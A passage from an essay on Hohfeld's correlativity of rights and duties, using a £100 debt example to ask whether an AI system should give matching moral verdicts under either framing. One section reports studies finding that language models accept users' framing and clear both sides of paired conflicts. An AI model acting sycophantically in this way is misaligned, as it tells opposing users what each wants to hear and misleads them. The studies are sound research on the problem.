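# Should an AI system give the same answer when one obligation is described as a right and as a duty?

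## One obligation, two descriptions

People can usually describe an obligation between two parties either as a right of the party who can claim something or as a duty of the party who has to act. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how the two descriptions relate, mostly to clear up confusions in legal reasoning. The relation now matters in practice too, because people ask AI systems moral questions in terms of both rights and duties. It is an open question whether a system should judge the two descriptions alike.

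A small debt is enough to work with. Mary owes John £100, due today. She has the money, but she is thinking of paying late so that she can help her sister with it. Someone who wants an AI system's opinion could put the obligation in either of these ways:

- John has a right against Mary that she pay him £100 today.
- Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100 today.

The rest of the story stays the same, and so does the final question of whether she may delay. A system that answers "no" after one sentence and "yes" after the other seems to have made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which answer is wrong. Whether it has depends a good deal on what "a right" means here, because the word has several meanings and only one of them corresponds to a duty.

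### Four senses of "a right"

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers tried to reduce every legal relation to "rights" and "duties", and then switched between senses of "right" mid-argument. He distinguished four senses and paired each with a correlate, the position another party must hold if the first party has the right. Mary's debt involves all four.

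| Sense of "a right" | What its holder has | Correlate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | Another party must do, or not do, some particular thing | Duty | John has a right that Mary pay him; Mary has a duty to John to pay |
| Liberty | No duty to refrain from the act | No-right | Mary has a right to spend her other savings on her sister; John has no right that she refrain |
| Power | The ability to change what someone must or may do | Liability | John has a right to cancel the debt; Mary's duty is open to being ended by him |
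| Immunity | Protection from another party's changing one's position | Disability | John's claim is safe if Mary simply declares the debt void; she has no ability to void it |

Hohfeld called a liberty a "privilege". In his scheme, "liability" means only that someone else can change your position, and the change may be welcome, as it would be for Mary.

Confusing the senses of "right" makes the debt case look harder than it is. John might insist on his right to the money and Mary on her right to help her sister, as though the two rights conflicted. Hohfeld found the same apparent conflict in an English shipping case, where the judge set one firm's right to protection in its trade against its rivals' right to run their business as they liked. Hohfeld replied that the first is a claim and the second a liberty, and that they cannot conflict because the liberty ends where the claim begins. Matthew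 Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), makes the same point with a £100 debt that a Mary owes a John, where "Mary owes John a legal duty to pay" is the negation of "Mary is at liberty, as regards John, not to pay". So if John has a claim to the money today, Mary has no liberty as regards him to hold it back until next week, though she remains free to help her sister in any other way she can.

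Only the claim-right and the duty matter for the question about AI systems. John's power to cancel the debt is different from Mary's duty to pay it, so we should not expect an AI system to give the same answer about both.

Hohfeld was writing about law, whereas "may she delay?" is a moral question here. But Japa Pallikkathayil (2025) notes in *Rethinking Rights* that philosophers widely take Hohfeld's distinctions to apply to moral rights too, even though they disagree about what rights are for.

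### The formula

A claim-right is a right that one party holds against another that the other do, or not do, some particular thing. A directed duty is a duty that one party owes to someone in particular, as opposed to a duty that nobody in particular can call their own due. Correlativity is the thesis that these always come together: S has a claim-right against T that T do A if and only if T owes S a duty to do A. Julian Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, states it in nearly those words. Writing R for the right and D for the duty gives

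R(S, T, A) if and only if D(T, S, A).

If S is John, T is Mary and A is "pay John £100 today", the left side is the first sentence about the debt and the right side is the second. The parties swap positions between the two sides, but the act is the same.

A fair comparison needs a rights sentence and a duty sentence with the same two parties, the same required act and the same degree of detail. "John has a right to his money" and "Mary owes John a duty to transfer £100 to him by midnight" don't match, because only the second sets a deadline. A system could consistently allow payment after midnight under the first and condemn it under the second. The rights sentence that matches Mary's duty is "John has a right that Mary transfer £100 to him by midnight".

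The formula also takes parties two at a time, but it can cover rights held against everybody if, as Hohfeld proposed, each such right is treated as many separate rights, one against each person. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) points this out in reply to critics. A landowner has a separate right against each neighbour and stranger that they keep off the land, and each of them has a matching duty. Mary's debt is a convenient example because it involves only one pair.

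*Rights Correlativity*, a paper on Hohfeld's scheme, separates three issues that are all called "correlativity": whether a right and its duty are mirror images, whether either can exist without the other, and whether one is the reason for the other. The formula addresses only the second issue. Quite a few philosophers dispute it even there, though many of their counterexamples depend on whether the two sentences really match.

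### What "Mary ought to pay" leaves out

The duty sentence needs the words "owes John". Without them it becomes "Mary ought to pay £100 today", which is true but omits whom she owes. Michael Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, contrasts "X has a duty to Y to do A" with "X has a duty to do A", and argues that these are different forms of judgment, so the first is not just the second with a detail added. In the notation above, D has a place for the person owed, whereas "ought" has places only for the agent and the act.

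Putting John's name back in as the payee does not repair the loss, because Mary could owe it to somebody else to pay him. Pallikkathayil discusses a case from the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan in which you promise your brother that you will give your sister £100. Theorists agree that your brother now has a claim-right that you do it. They disagree about whether your sister has one (the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought not, and Kramer thinks she does). Sreenivasan thinks everyone should accept that your sister's daughter has none, even if your sister will spend the money on her. A person can therefore benefit from a payment without having a claim to it. Kramer also imagines a state that requires adults to report their parents' disloyal remarks to a surveillance agency. The duty is about the parents, but nobody would suppose that the children owe it to them.

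In practice, this determines who gets a say. In *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), Stephen Darwall argues that only the person who received a promise can release the promiser, insist on performance, claim an apology if it does not come, or forgive. The same holds for the debt. If John messages Mary that next week is fine, the delay stops being a problem, at least as far as he is concerned, but the same message from Mary's mother changes nothing. A system given only "Mary ought to pay" cannot determine whose agreement would count.

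Darwall adds that the inference runs in only one direction. If Mary owes it to John to pay, then other things being equal she ought to pay. But there may be things people ought to do that they owe to no one, and he tentatively suggests the obligation not to destroy beauty wantonly as an example. "Mary ought to pay" therefore can't serve as the duty half of a matched pair, because it leaves out that she owes the payment to John. If a tester compared it with "John has a right that Mary pay" and got different answers, that omission might explain the difference.

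### What would have to agree

Suppose a system replies to one of the two sentences about the debt, "No, Mary shouldn't delay without John's agreement. Only something serious, such as her sister losing her home tonight, could change that. If she just pays late, she wrongs John. He is entitled to count on the date. She could ring him now and ask for another week." These five sentences have different functions, and they may not all need to carry over to the reply to the other wording.

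The opening "no" is the verdict, the part of an answer that classes an act as required, permitted or wrong. Correlativity bears directly on the verdict. If the right and the duty hold in exactly the same circumstances, then replacing one with the other in the story doesn't change what follows about the delay. The verdict need not be "no", though, because claims can be outweighed. *Rights* (2005, revised 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a starving man who takes the pie cooling on your window sill. He may be justified, but he still owes you an apology, and compensation if he can manage it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that he permissibly "infringed" your right rather than "violated" it. Mary, too, might be justified in paying late and still have to make it up to John.

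The next point of comparison is strength, meaning how great the sister's need would have to be to change the verdict. Strength can differ even when the verdicts match, and the difference would show only if the sister's need grew. A system might answer "no" in both wordings, but let a threatened eviction outweigh Mary's duty while holding that only a threat to life could outweigh John's right.

The claim that both descriptions give the obligation equal strength is less secure than the claim that they support the same verdict. The encyclopedia entry reports Sreenivasan's point that a claim-right entails a duty with a certain structure but not a certain force. The definition settles whom Mary owes, but not how strong her duty is. The word "right" also suggests importance. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat ordinary social aims, although some rights are trivial, such as your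 right that a friend who promised to check on your houseplants does so. Someone could accept the formula and still feel that "right" names something weightier than "duty" does, so the case for equal strength has to rest on more than the formula.

Whom the late payment would wrong is another separate question. In a simple debt, the answer is probably John. But Jonker distinguishes the thesis that rights go with duties from a second thesis, which he traces to Jeremy Bentham, that S has a right against T that T do A if and only if T wrongs S by inappropriately failing to do A. Jonker defends both. Nico Cornell rejects the second. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, his book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025) argues that wrongs and rights violations can each occur without the other. In one of his earlier examples, a person overhears a lie meant for someone else, acts on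 it and comes to harm. The liar may have wronged the eavesdropper without owing the eavesdropper the truth. If Cornell is right, agreement about what Mary must do does not guarantee agreement about whom she wrongs.

The explanation, that John is entitled to count on the date, could reasonably vary too. Joseph Raz held that a right is the ground of a duty, not the same thing described differently. On his view, John's right to the payment explains why Mary must pay, but her duty does not explain his right. A system that gave its reasons in a different order for the two sentences might be reflecting that asymmetry.

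Practical advice depends on what the person asking can do, so good advice for John differs from good advice for Mary. John can waive the debt, extend it or press for payment, while Mary can ask for more time.

The same-answer requirement is that a system give both members of a matched pair the same verdict, with the same strength. It covers only the verdict and its strength, so requiring the answers to agree on who was wronged, the explanation or the advice would take a separate argument for each.

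### Why the question arises for AI systems

A friend whom Mary asks about the debt will probably never hear from John, but a widely used chatbot may well get questions from both, and neither will see the other's answer. Each will also describe the debt in their own terms. In *Social Sycophancy*, Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and colleagues (2025) describe personal advice as the most common use of language models and observe that requests for it tend to contain assumptions. The eight models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025, accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses to open-ended advice questions, compared with 60% for human advisers. "Framing" there covers much more than the choice between two moral words, so the figures give some reason to check whether models treat rights and duties differently, but do not show that they do.

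People's choice of words probably depends on their side of the dispute. John will more naturally ask about his right, and Mary about what she has to do. Jonker sees a similar split in public argument, where movements that seek protection speak of rights, and talk of duties turns attention to what particular people must do. If the wording shifted the verdict, a system could tell John that Mary must pay today and Mary that she can pay next week. Both might then hold more firmly to their positions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that even brief exchanges with overly agreeable models left people less willing to repair a conflict and surer that they were in the right.

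Alek Klem and Uwe Peters (2026) tested for something close to the John-and-Mary outcome in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and paired each post with a version told by the other party, the one at fault. They then counted how often a model cleared both narrators, which they argue requires inconsistent moral judgments. DeepSeek's model cleared both in 43% of pairs through its consumer website and in 82.3% through the interface for developers. The two versions differ in who narrates and whose interests the narrator favors, so a consistent system should give them opposite answers. The same-answer requirement applies instead to matched pairs, which differ only in vocabulary.

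## When a right and a duty match

Mary's debt makes matched pairs look easy to write because it has two named parties, a sum and a date. Many other rights and duties are broader or vaguer, and some concern people nobody can name yet. Most well-known counterexamples to correlativity involve cases like these, so whether they work depends on what counts as a match.

### Holder, bearer, act and detail

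Jonker uses "calibration" to mean that the sentence about the right and the sentence about the duty have the same right-holder, duty-bearer and act. "Mary's bank owes John a duty to pay him £100 today" does not match John's right against Mary, even if the same money would end up in his account, because the duty belongs to the bank instead of Mary.

The level of detail is easier to overlook. Jonker quotes a rule from Kramer's earlier work that a right correlates only with a duty of the same specificity, because the two must have the same content. Comparing a broad right with a narrow duty therefore provides no evidence against correlativity. Jonker finds three ways a description can lack detail, and in each case the right and the duty can lack the same detail.

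| What the description leaves open | Right | Matching duty |
|---|---|---|
| It is general: it covers many acts | John has a right that Mary not harm him | Mary owes John a duty not to harm him |
| It is unspecified: the act depends on circumstances | Citizens have a right that their government do whatever lets them take part in politics | The government owes its citizens a duty to do whatever lets them take part in politics |
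| It is indefinite: it identifies a party only by a description | The first runner across the line has a right that the organisers hand over the trophy | The organisers owe the first runner across the line a duty to hand over the trophy |

### Duties to art and to friends

As Jonker reconstructs it, Joseph Raz's argument about art has two premises. The first is that some duties do not come from anybody's rights. The duty to respect works of art, for example, comes from the value of art. The second is that no rights correspond to these duties, since paintings don't have rights. It follows that some duties have no matching right.

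Jonker can accept all of this, because correlativity applies only to directed duties, meaning duties owed to someone, and people don't owe respect for art to anyone. To undermine the thesis, Raz would need an example of a duty that T owes to S even though S has no right to its performance.

This reply seems right, though it narrows the thesis. Correlativity does not cover the duty to respect art, so nobody can build a matched pair from that duty. The thesis also risks becoming empty if its defenders may reclassify any awkward duty as one owed to no one. Jonker argues that it is not a tautology, since somebody might still find a directed duty without a right. That defence works only if we can tell whom a person owes without first checking who has a right. The signs Darwall lists for promises help here, since a painting cannot release anyone from a duty or forgive them.

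Friendship is a better test because the duty does look directed. Your friend has had a bad day and wants to complain about it. You owe it to her to listen, yet it sounds strange to say that she has a right to have you listen. If both impressions are correct, this is a directed duty without a right.

Jonker rejects the impression that she has no right. He suspects the sentence sounds strange because people associate rights with enforcement, and a friend who forced you to listen would destroy the friendship. But a claim-right only gives its holder the standing to claim the act. If your attention is divided between your friend and a television advert, she gets to say where it should go, and Jonker points out that people take this for granted in everyday tiffs ("Hey, I'm talking to you!"). He also considers a subtler version of Raz's point, in which the duty to listen is part of what makes the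 relationship a friendship but her standing to complain is not. He replies that the duty is then no longer directed, so it no longer bears on the argument, just as the duty to respect art did not.

The reply about standing is fairly convincing, since an ignored friend has a complaint that a bystander lacks. But it requires a thin notion of a right, with no suggestion of force. Many people take the word to mean more than that, and a system asked about the friend's "right" might reasonably think the question is about what she can insist on. The two sentences about listening match under Jonker's definition, but they would be a poor first test of whether a system is consistent.

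### One right, many duties

Joseph Raz (1988) gives another argument in *The Nature of Rights*, based on rights that are broader than any of the duties they support. He says a right to personal security is the foundation of several duties, including the duties not to assault, rape or imprison, but does not require others to protect a person from every accident or injury. None of these duties has the same content as the right, so the right seems to have no matching duty.

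Kramer's rule about specificity answers this. The right to security matches an equally broad duty to respect it, and the duty not to assault John matches John's narrower right that others not assault him. Raz can still hold that the broad right justifies the narrow duties, and Kramer freely concedes this, according to Michael Green's Jotwell review of Kramer's 2024 book on rights. For example, a broad right to privacy matches an equally broad duty to respect privacy. Once someone has shown that I have a duty not to open your mail, you have a right that I not open it.

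This is the strongest reply to Raz, and it has few drawbacks, but the duty must be stated with the same limits as the right. The right to security excludes many accidents, so "keep John safe" would be too demanding to be its matching duty. Changing the level of detail along with the vocabulary is also risky. Raz denies that a general right entails every particular right that looks like an instance of it, because someone may have a right to free speech without having a right to libel people. A system that turned "Ann has a right to free speech" into "her neighbours owe her a duty to put up with her libels" would have made the claim more specific as well as swapping a right for a duty, and correlativity supports only the swap.

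Raz's case about political participation is harder to handle. He says that the right to participate is old, but that it justifies a duty on the government to publish its plans before deciding on them, and its reasons afterwards, only in modern states with enormous bureaucracies. Because new circumstances can produce new duties from the same right, Raz concludes that no closed list of duties corresponds to a right. He criticises most statements of correlativity for assuming that one could state a right in full by listing established duties.

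Jonker matches the right to participate with an equally vague government duty to do whatever secures political participation. He suggests that this duty may have required answering freedom of information requests in the twentieth century, and may require giving people access to the president's social media feed in the twenty-first. The duty to publish plans could instead be paired with a right to see them, but that would leave the older and vaguer right to participate without a matching duty.

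This preserves the formula, but the duty gives almost no guidance. An official who knows only that she must do whatever secures participation does not know whether to publish the plans. The right is equally uninformative, so the two match. Still, a system asked about the plans would need the same facts about the society under both wordings. If a tester supplied those facts with only one wording, a difference in the answers would not show that the wording caused it.

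Raz wrote that English law recognised a right to political participation, but that the government's duty to publish its plans was moral, not legal. A legal right and a moral duty do not match, even when the parties and the act are the same. Examples that compare a broad right with narrow duties are easy to find, partly because speakers tend to word rights broadly and duties narrowly.

### When one of the parties is missing

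The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick took his counterexample from the *Succession (Scotland) Act 1964*, under which the surviving children of a person who dies without a will "shall have right to the whole of the intestate estate". As Jonker reports it, MacCormick argues that the children acquire this right before anybody has become executor, the person who distributes the estate. At that point nobody has a duty to pass the property on, because the parent is dead and there is no executor. The right already has a legal effect, since someone with a right in a solvent estate gets preference when the court confirms an executor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* cites the case to support the view that claim-rights can arguably exist without correlative duties, but notes that Kramer disagrees.

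Kramer answers that the children have a right that nobody interfere with the distribution, and that everyone has the matching duty from the start. Jonker doubts that this is all the statute gives them, since it also seems to give them a claim that somebody actually distribute the estate. He proposes that the duty matching this claim has an indefinite bearer. Whoever will become executor owes the children a duty to distribute their share, and the children have a right against whoever that will be.

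Kramer's reply is simpler, but it identifies a duty that matches a different right from the one that raised the problem. Jonker's reply answers MacCormick's question, but it implies a duty that nobody can yet be blamed for neglecting. That seems acceptable. People can make sense of a job description before anyone has filled the post, and whether the obligation is described as a right or a duty, nobody has yet failed the children on the day after the death.

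Jonker then reverses the problem, so that the missing party is the one who would hold the right. In a case he calls Wrongful Life, a woman knows that if she does not use birth control she will have a child who suffers agony for its whole life. She does not use it, and the child is born. The argument against correlativity runs as follows:

1. She owed it to any child she might have not to bring this about.
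2. When she made the choice there was no child to have a right that she use birth control, and once the child exists it is too late for such a right to help.
3. So she owed a directed duty to which no right corresponded.

One could avoid the problem by denying the first premise. Perhaps her only reason was to avoid adding to the suffering in the world, and she owed that to nobody. Jonker agrees that she had this reason but thinks that what her own child would go through gave her another. The child would have a special standing to blame her and demand that she make amends, which suggests that she owed the duty to someone. He therefore says that she owed it to "whoever would otherwise be born", and that this same unnamed person had the right.

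An obvious objection is that nobody may ever fit the description. If she does use birth control, the right belongs to a child who never exists. Jonker replies that existence matters less than it seems to, since we lock our doors against thieves who never come and sensibly speak of future people's right to a clean environment. The comparison with thieves is weak, because a thief who never comes can be a reason to lock the door without having a right. Jonker's better argument is that the right and the duty are equally odd. If it makes no sense for an unnamed, possibly non-existent child to have a right, it also makes no sense for the mother to owe that child anything. We should then call her duty undirected, so there is still no directed duty without a right.

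This defence raises a problem for two theories of what rights are. On the interest theory, a right protects something that is typically good for its holder. On the will theory, the holder of a right is the person with the competence and authority to control the matching duty, for example by waiving it. It isn't clear that "whoever would otherwise be born" has interests in the relevant sense, and it is even harder to see how such a person could waive anything. Jonker suspects that both theories can accommodate the defence but doesn't settle the question.

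His last case, Immigration Trap, avoids the worry about non-existent people. X lives in a country whose law gives no standing to anyone outside its borders, and sets a trap on the border. Y crosses, is hurt and may now sue. Before crossing, Y existed but by stipulation had no legal right in that country, not even a conditional one. Yet X surely had a legal duty not to injure anyone who crossed.

What X owed, and to whom, depends on where the condition "if this person crosses" goes. Let i stand for any person who might cross, and let D(X, i, A) mean that X owes i a duty to do A. There are at least three options:

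- **The condition is part of the act.** For every i, D(X, i, avoid injuring i if i crosses). X then owed Y something before Y crossed, when Y had no rights, so correlativity fails.
- **The condition comes before the duty.** For every i, if i crosses, then D(X, i, avoid injuring i). Y's right and X's duty both begin when Y crosses, so correlativity survives.
- **The condition describes the holder.** D(X, whoever crosses, avoid injuring that person). The matching right belongs to whoever crosses, and correlativity survives here too.

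Jonker prefers the version in which the condition describes the holder. If the duty began only when somebody crossed, X would have no duty while setting the trap at an empty border, which seems wrong. A defender could say that X had a "potential" duty then, but Jonker admits that the two surviving versions may in that case be the same view in different notation. We don't have to put the condition inside the act, so the case does not refute correlativity. It does show that a right and a duty can fail to match because of where one clause is placed. For example, "X owes whoever crosses the border a duty not to injure them" matches a right of whoever crosses, but not "Y has a right that X not injure Y" if Y is still at home.

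### Perry's attempt to refute correlativity

Ronen Perry's *Correlativity* (2009) aimed to refute Hohfeld's thesis with a single valid counterexample. Perry thought earlier attempts had failed, mostly because they left out somebody who could owe the missing duty or hold the missing right. Kramer's reply to MacCormick identifies such missing parties.

Perry's own argument concerns private law, which governs relations between individuals. He says some of its duties are abstract, meaning they ban a type of conduct without reference to specific victims. Breaching such a duty may create a further duty to compensate, which has a matching right, but the original duty need not have one. His evidence is that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, lets people recover for harm caused by a breach that happened before they became legal persons. An example would be a child born with injuries from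 a car crash during the pregnancy. The driver breached a duty before the child could have had any legal right, so in Perry's view that duty had no matching right.

How much this case refutes depends on whether the driver owed the duty to anyone. If he owed it to nobody in particular, Perry has a counterexample to the claim that every duty has a matching right, but the formula linking claim-rights to directed duties still holds. If he owed it to whoever might be hurt, we can apply Jonker's treatment of Immigration Trap and say that whoever might be hurt has the right. The second description seems better because it explains why the child, rather than some other member of the public, can sue. But it also requires us to accept the same indefinite right-holders as before, and anyone who finds those intolerable has reason to side with Perry, at least about the law.

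### Charity

Perry's argument would most weaken the position of Kramer, who defends the stronger claim that every duty has a right-holder. That claim looks least natural for duties of charity. Joel Feinberg (1970) observed in *The Nature and Value of Rights* that these duties require us to contribute to one or another of many eligible recipients, none of whom can claim the contribution as their due.

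Feinberg traced the difficulty to the history of the word "duty". It originally meant something due to someone, like the repayment of a debt or the dues of a club, and in that sense every duty comes with a right. Later it came to cover anything a person must do, whatever the reason. For example, a motorist has a legal duty to stop at a red light, but no particular person can claim the stop as a creditor claims payment, although Feinberg adds that we sometimes do owe it to other motorists. *Addressing the Addressive Theory of Rights* (Bowen, 2021) gives beneficence and the environment as the usual examples of undirected duties, which are owed to no one in particular, and contrasts them with a promise to water a friend's flowers.

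According to a review, *Matthew Kramer, Rights and Right-holding*, Kramer holds that even the duties to pay taxes and give to charity have corresponding right-holders. In his view, people owe their taxes to the system of governance that imposes them. They owe charity to the various charities "disjunctively" (to one or another of them), to the system of governance if the law requires it, and also to themselves. He defends the last part by arguing that acting morally is typically good for the person who does it. The reviewer thinks this may go too far, because Hohfeld's relations were supposed to hold between two different parties, and finds no evidence in Hohfeld's text that every duty has a corresponding right. The objection seems sound, but it doesn't affect the formula, which doesn't include the claim that every duty is owed to someone.

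A duty may be owed to people even if none of them has a right to everything it requires. Jonker discusses a duty to give 10% of one's income to those most in need, where no single needy person has a right to the whole 10%. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace suggests that the giver owes it to each of them to do her fair share towards relieving their need. Jonker offers an alternative in which the giver owes a definite share of her income to some members of the group, whom she may be free to choose.

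These readings differ over who can complain. Suppose Ann gives nothing. On Feinberg's view, she has failed in a duty, but no particular person can say she has withheld what was theirs. On Wallace's view, every needy person can complain that she has not done her share. If she gives the full amount to one clinic, people elsewhere have no complaint on any of these readings, as long as her choice was fair. On Jonker's alternative, some recipients have a claim to the money, but until Ann chooses there may be no fact about which ones. He says only further moral inquiry can settle which reading is correct.

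A tester who pairs "the poor have a right to Ann's money" with "Ann has a duty to give to charity" has therefore taken a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to. A system that accepts only the second sentence may simply agree with Feinberg. The tester could instead use a pair that follows Wallace's pattern: "Each person in need has a right that Ann do her fair share" and "Ann owes each person in need a duty to do her fair share". These sentences match whether or not they are true. If Feinberg is right, a system should reject both.

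### Two false conversions

A system can mistake a matching right and duty for a mismatched pair because they are badly worded. It can also make the opposite mistake and convert a duty into a right that does not exist.

In Kramer's imaginary state, one law requires adults to report their parents' disloyal remarks to a surveillance agency. Another requires adults under 65 with incomes above a certain level to pay each living parent at least $5,000 a year. "He has a legal duty to pay his parents" and "he has a legal duty to report his parents" have the same grammar. A system that always turned the object of the verb into the right-holder would correctly conclude that the parents have a right to be paid, but absurdly conclude that they have a right to be reported. Kramer says that the son owes the reporting duty to the system of governance, and more specifically to the agency.

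Both theories of rights support this result. On the interest theory, $5,000 a year is typically good for the person who gets it, whereas being reported to a surveillance agency is typically bad. On the will theory, the right belongs to whoever controls the duty, and the parents presumably cannot call off the report. The theories disagree about many other cases, but a system can avoid this error without choosing between them. It needs to ask whom the son owes the duty to before it writes the sentence about rights. Here he owes it to the agency, so the matching sentence is "The agency has a right that he report his parents."

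The other mistake is to infer a permission from a protection. In Kramer's example, Mary can have a claim-right that John not prevent her from doing something, even while she owes John a duty not to do it. If she sets off for her sister's house with the £100 in her purse, she has a right against John that he not snatch the purse, but she still owes him a duty not to withhold the money. Her right matches John's duty to leave the purse alone, and that duty does not determine whether she may delay payment.

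Philosophers discuss such cases as a "right to do wrong". The encyclopedia entry on legal rights quotes Ronald Dworkin's example of someone who has a right to spend his money on gambling although he ought to spend it in a more worthwhile way. Dworkin means that it would be wrong for others to interfere. Some philosophers deny that morality contains any such rights. Feinberg's definition also counts against them, since he holds that a person with a legal claim-right to something must be at liberty with respect to it. That fits a creditor, who is free to take the money he can claim. On Feinberg's definition, Mary would not have a claim-right to keep the £100 back, but she could still have a claim-right that John not snatch her purse. It is therefore unsafe to infer that someone is permitted to do something because she is protected from interference.

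The reverse inference also fails. If someone is at liberty to do a thing, it does not follow that others must not interfere. Green calls drawing that conclusion "the cardinal Hohfeldian sin". For example, you may have no specific legal claim to walk down a public street. The encyclopedia entry explains that, in practice, other prohibitions protect your walk, such as those on assault, harassment and false imprisonment. These cover many kinds of interference, but not necessarily all.

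### A checklist

Four questions are enough to sort most pairs:

1. Is the right a claim on another party's conduct, and does the duty sentence say to whom the bearer owes the duty?
2. Is the holder of the right the one to whom the bearer owes the duty, and is the bearer the same in both sentences? If a sentence identifies a party by a description, the other sentence should use the same description.
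3. Do both sentences require the same act, with the same deadline, conditions and exceptions?
4. Are both equally general or specific, and are both legal or both moral?

The first example is the pair "Ann's friend has a right that Ann water her flowers this week" and "Ann owes her friend a duty to water her flowers this week". If both sentences describe the moral effect of a promise, they pass the test on every question.

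"John has a right against Mary to personal security" and "Mary owes John a duty not to assault him" fail on the third and fourth questions. Mary could fulfil the duty and still violate the right, for instance by locking John in a cellar. A tester can make them match by narrowing the right to "John has a right that Mary not assault him".

"The children have a right to their father's estate" and "the executor owes the children a duty to distribute the estate" do not match before there is an executor. The first sentence leaves out who has to act, while the second seems to refer to somebody who already holds the post. A system could accept the right and reject the duty simply because the post is vacant. The sentences match if they are reworded as "the children have a right that whoever becomes executor distribute the estate to them" and "whoever becomes executor owes the children a duty to distribute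 the estate to them".

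## One fact, or two that always go together

Even if correlativity holds, John's right and Mary's duty might still be two things. The thesis only concerns when each exists, and things can always occur together without being the same. A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, for example, but one of these is a fact about lengths and the other is a fact about angles. Someone who accepts correlativity could take at least three positions on the debt:

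- Identity: there is one relation between John and Mary, which people can describe from either end.
- Accompaniment: there are two facts, John's right and Mary's duty, and neither can exist without the other.
- Explanation: there are two facts, and one of them is the reason for the other.

The best-known images suggest that a right and its corresponding duty are a single fact. In a passage Jonker quotes, Kramer compared them to a slope that goes up when viewed from below and down when viewed from above. Feinberg wrote that a creditor's right and a debtor's duty are "precisely the same relation seen from two different vantage points". But Kramer's 2025 definition of correlativity is weaker. It requires only that "John has a claim-right" and "Mary owes John a duty" entail each other, which two separate facts could do. Jonker also makes only the weaker claim, and says he doesn't mean to defend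 equivalence.

### Taller and shorter

Identity is easiest to understand through converse relations. The converse of a relation is what you get by swapping the parties' places. If Eve is taller than Bob, then Bob is shorter than Eve, and these seem to be two ways of reporting one fact, since there is only one difference in height between them. The two sides of the formula for correlativity swap the parties in the same way.

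Rights and duties resemble converses in other ways too. John's right and Mary's duty both begin when she borrows the money, and both end when she repays it or he forgives the debt. Once Mary owes John the duty, nothing more has to happen for him to have the right.

The comparison works less well when people give reasons. "Bob is shorter than Eve because Eve is taller than Bob" explains nothing, but "Mary must pay because John has a right to the money" sounds like an explanation. If the right and the duty were one fact, that fact would be explaining itself. Someone who thinks they are one fact could reply that "because John has a right" is shorthand for "because John lent Mary the money", which is what gave him the right. This seems plausible for debts, because the loan explains his right and her duty equally well. It may be less plausible for rights that don't arise from a transaction.

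Another objection is that a right is good to have and a duty is a burden. *Correlativity and its Logic*, a 2019 article on legal relations, criticises the popular comparison with a mirror image on these grounds. It points out that receiving the benefit of a claim-right no more mirrors discharging a duty than sore knuckles mirror a bloody nose. But a punch is still a single event, even though it hurts two people in different ways. The article also accepts that, where the conduct is the same, describing it from one side entails the description from the other.

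It also discusses Aristotle's argument that if it is just for one party to do something, it is just for the other party to undergo it. Aristotle warned that this holds only if the parties stay the same, since it may be just for A to kill B without being just for C to kill B. Matched pairs meet that condition. Paying benefits John and burdens Mary, but the verdict is about whether Mary may pay late. A system could think that a late payment would hurt John far more than a prompt one would hurt Mary, and it would have the same reason to think so under either wording.

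### When the right explains the duty

Feinberg wrote that the right and the duty are the same relation, then immediately added that this was not quite accurate, because claim-rights are "somehow prior to" their duties. On his view, if Nip has a claim-right against Tuck, Tuck has a duty to Nip because of that right. Nip is due something from Tuck, so Tuck must do something.

Raz makes this priority part of his definition. He proposes that someone has a right if they can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. Interests justify rights, and rights justify duties. Raz describes rights as intermediate conclusions in arguments from ultimate values to duties, and he thinks this makes them useful because people who disagree about the values can still agree on the rights.

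He concludes that translating statements of rights into statements of duties is a mistake. On his view, "Children have a right to education" entails "There is a duty to provide education for children", but the reverse doesn't hold, because only the first implies that the duty rests on the children's interests. A state might have a duty to educate children for the sake of its economy. But the two sentences aren't a matched pair, since the second doesn't specify to whom the duty is owed. "The state owes children a duty to educate them" restores much of the missing information, at least for anyone who thinks we owe duties to those whose interests justify them. The example therefore shows that a right is more than a plain duty, but not that it is more than a duty owed to someone.

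Raz also argues that someone can know that every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents or the community must provide it. This doesn't settle the matter either, because you can know that Eve is taller than somebody in the room without knowing who is shorter than her, and that doesn't make "taller" prior to "shorter".

Other philosophers treat the duty as more basic than the right. Richard Brandt, whom Raz criticises, defined a person's right to something as somebody's overall obligation to secure it for them if they wish. On this approach, talk of a right is a way of talking about the duty. Raz also considers the view that John must serve Judy's interests purely because, as a person, he owes respect to all other persons. He replies that this would at best give John a duty with no corresponding right, since Judy's interest would not be the reason for it.

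A disagreement of this kind could probably change a verdict. Suppose John, in the debt case, is rich and would hardly notice the £100, but hasn't let Mary off. Someone who thinks her duty rests on his interest in having the money may conclude that a week's delay is fine. Raz would probably be stricter. He holds that people have an interest in forming voluntary bonds with others, which gives them an interest in having promises to them kept even if the promised act does them no good. If the same is true of debts, John's wealth makes less difference, and someone who puts duties first might think it makes none.

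These are disagreements between moral theories, though, and swapping "right" for "duty" doesn't settle them. If a system relied on John's need for the money under one wording and on the importance of keeping agreements under the other, it would have changed its view of why debts matter when only the wording had changed. It should apply whichever explanation it accepts to both sentences.

### A right that outlasts the duty

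The explanation position becomes more troublesome if a right can exist without the duty it would normally explain. Raz says a right justifies a duty unless conflicting considerations counteract it, so John's right might be expected to survive when Mary's duty does not. Raz mostly avoids this result for particular rights. Where free speech doesn't extend to libel, for instance, the particular right and the particular duty both disappear.

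Brendan de Kenessey (2019), in *Distinguishing Directed Obligation*, accepts the split. He thinks of a right as an input to deliberation, one consideration to weigh among others, and of an obligation to someone as an output, something we reach only after weighing everything. His main example comes from Feinberg. A hiker caught in a blizzard will probably freeze to death unless he breaks into a locked, empty cabin. De Kenessey argues roughly as follows:

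1. The owner has a right that the hiker stay out, but all things considered the hiker ought to break in.
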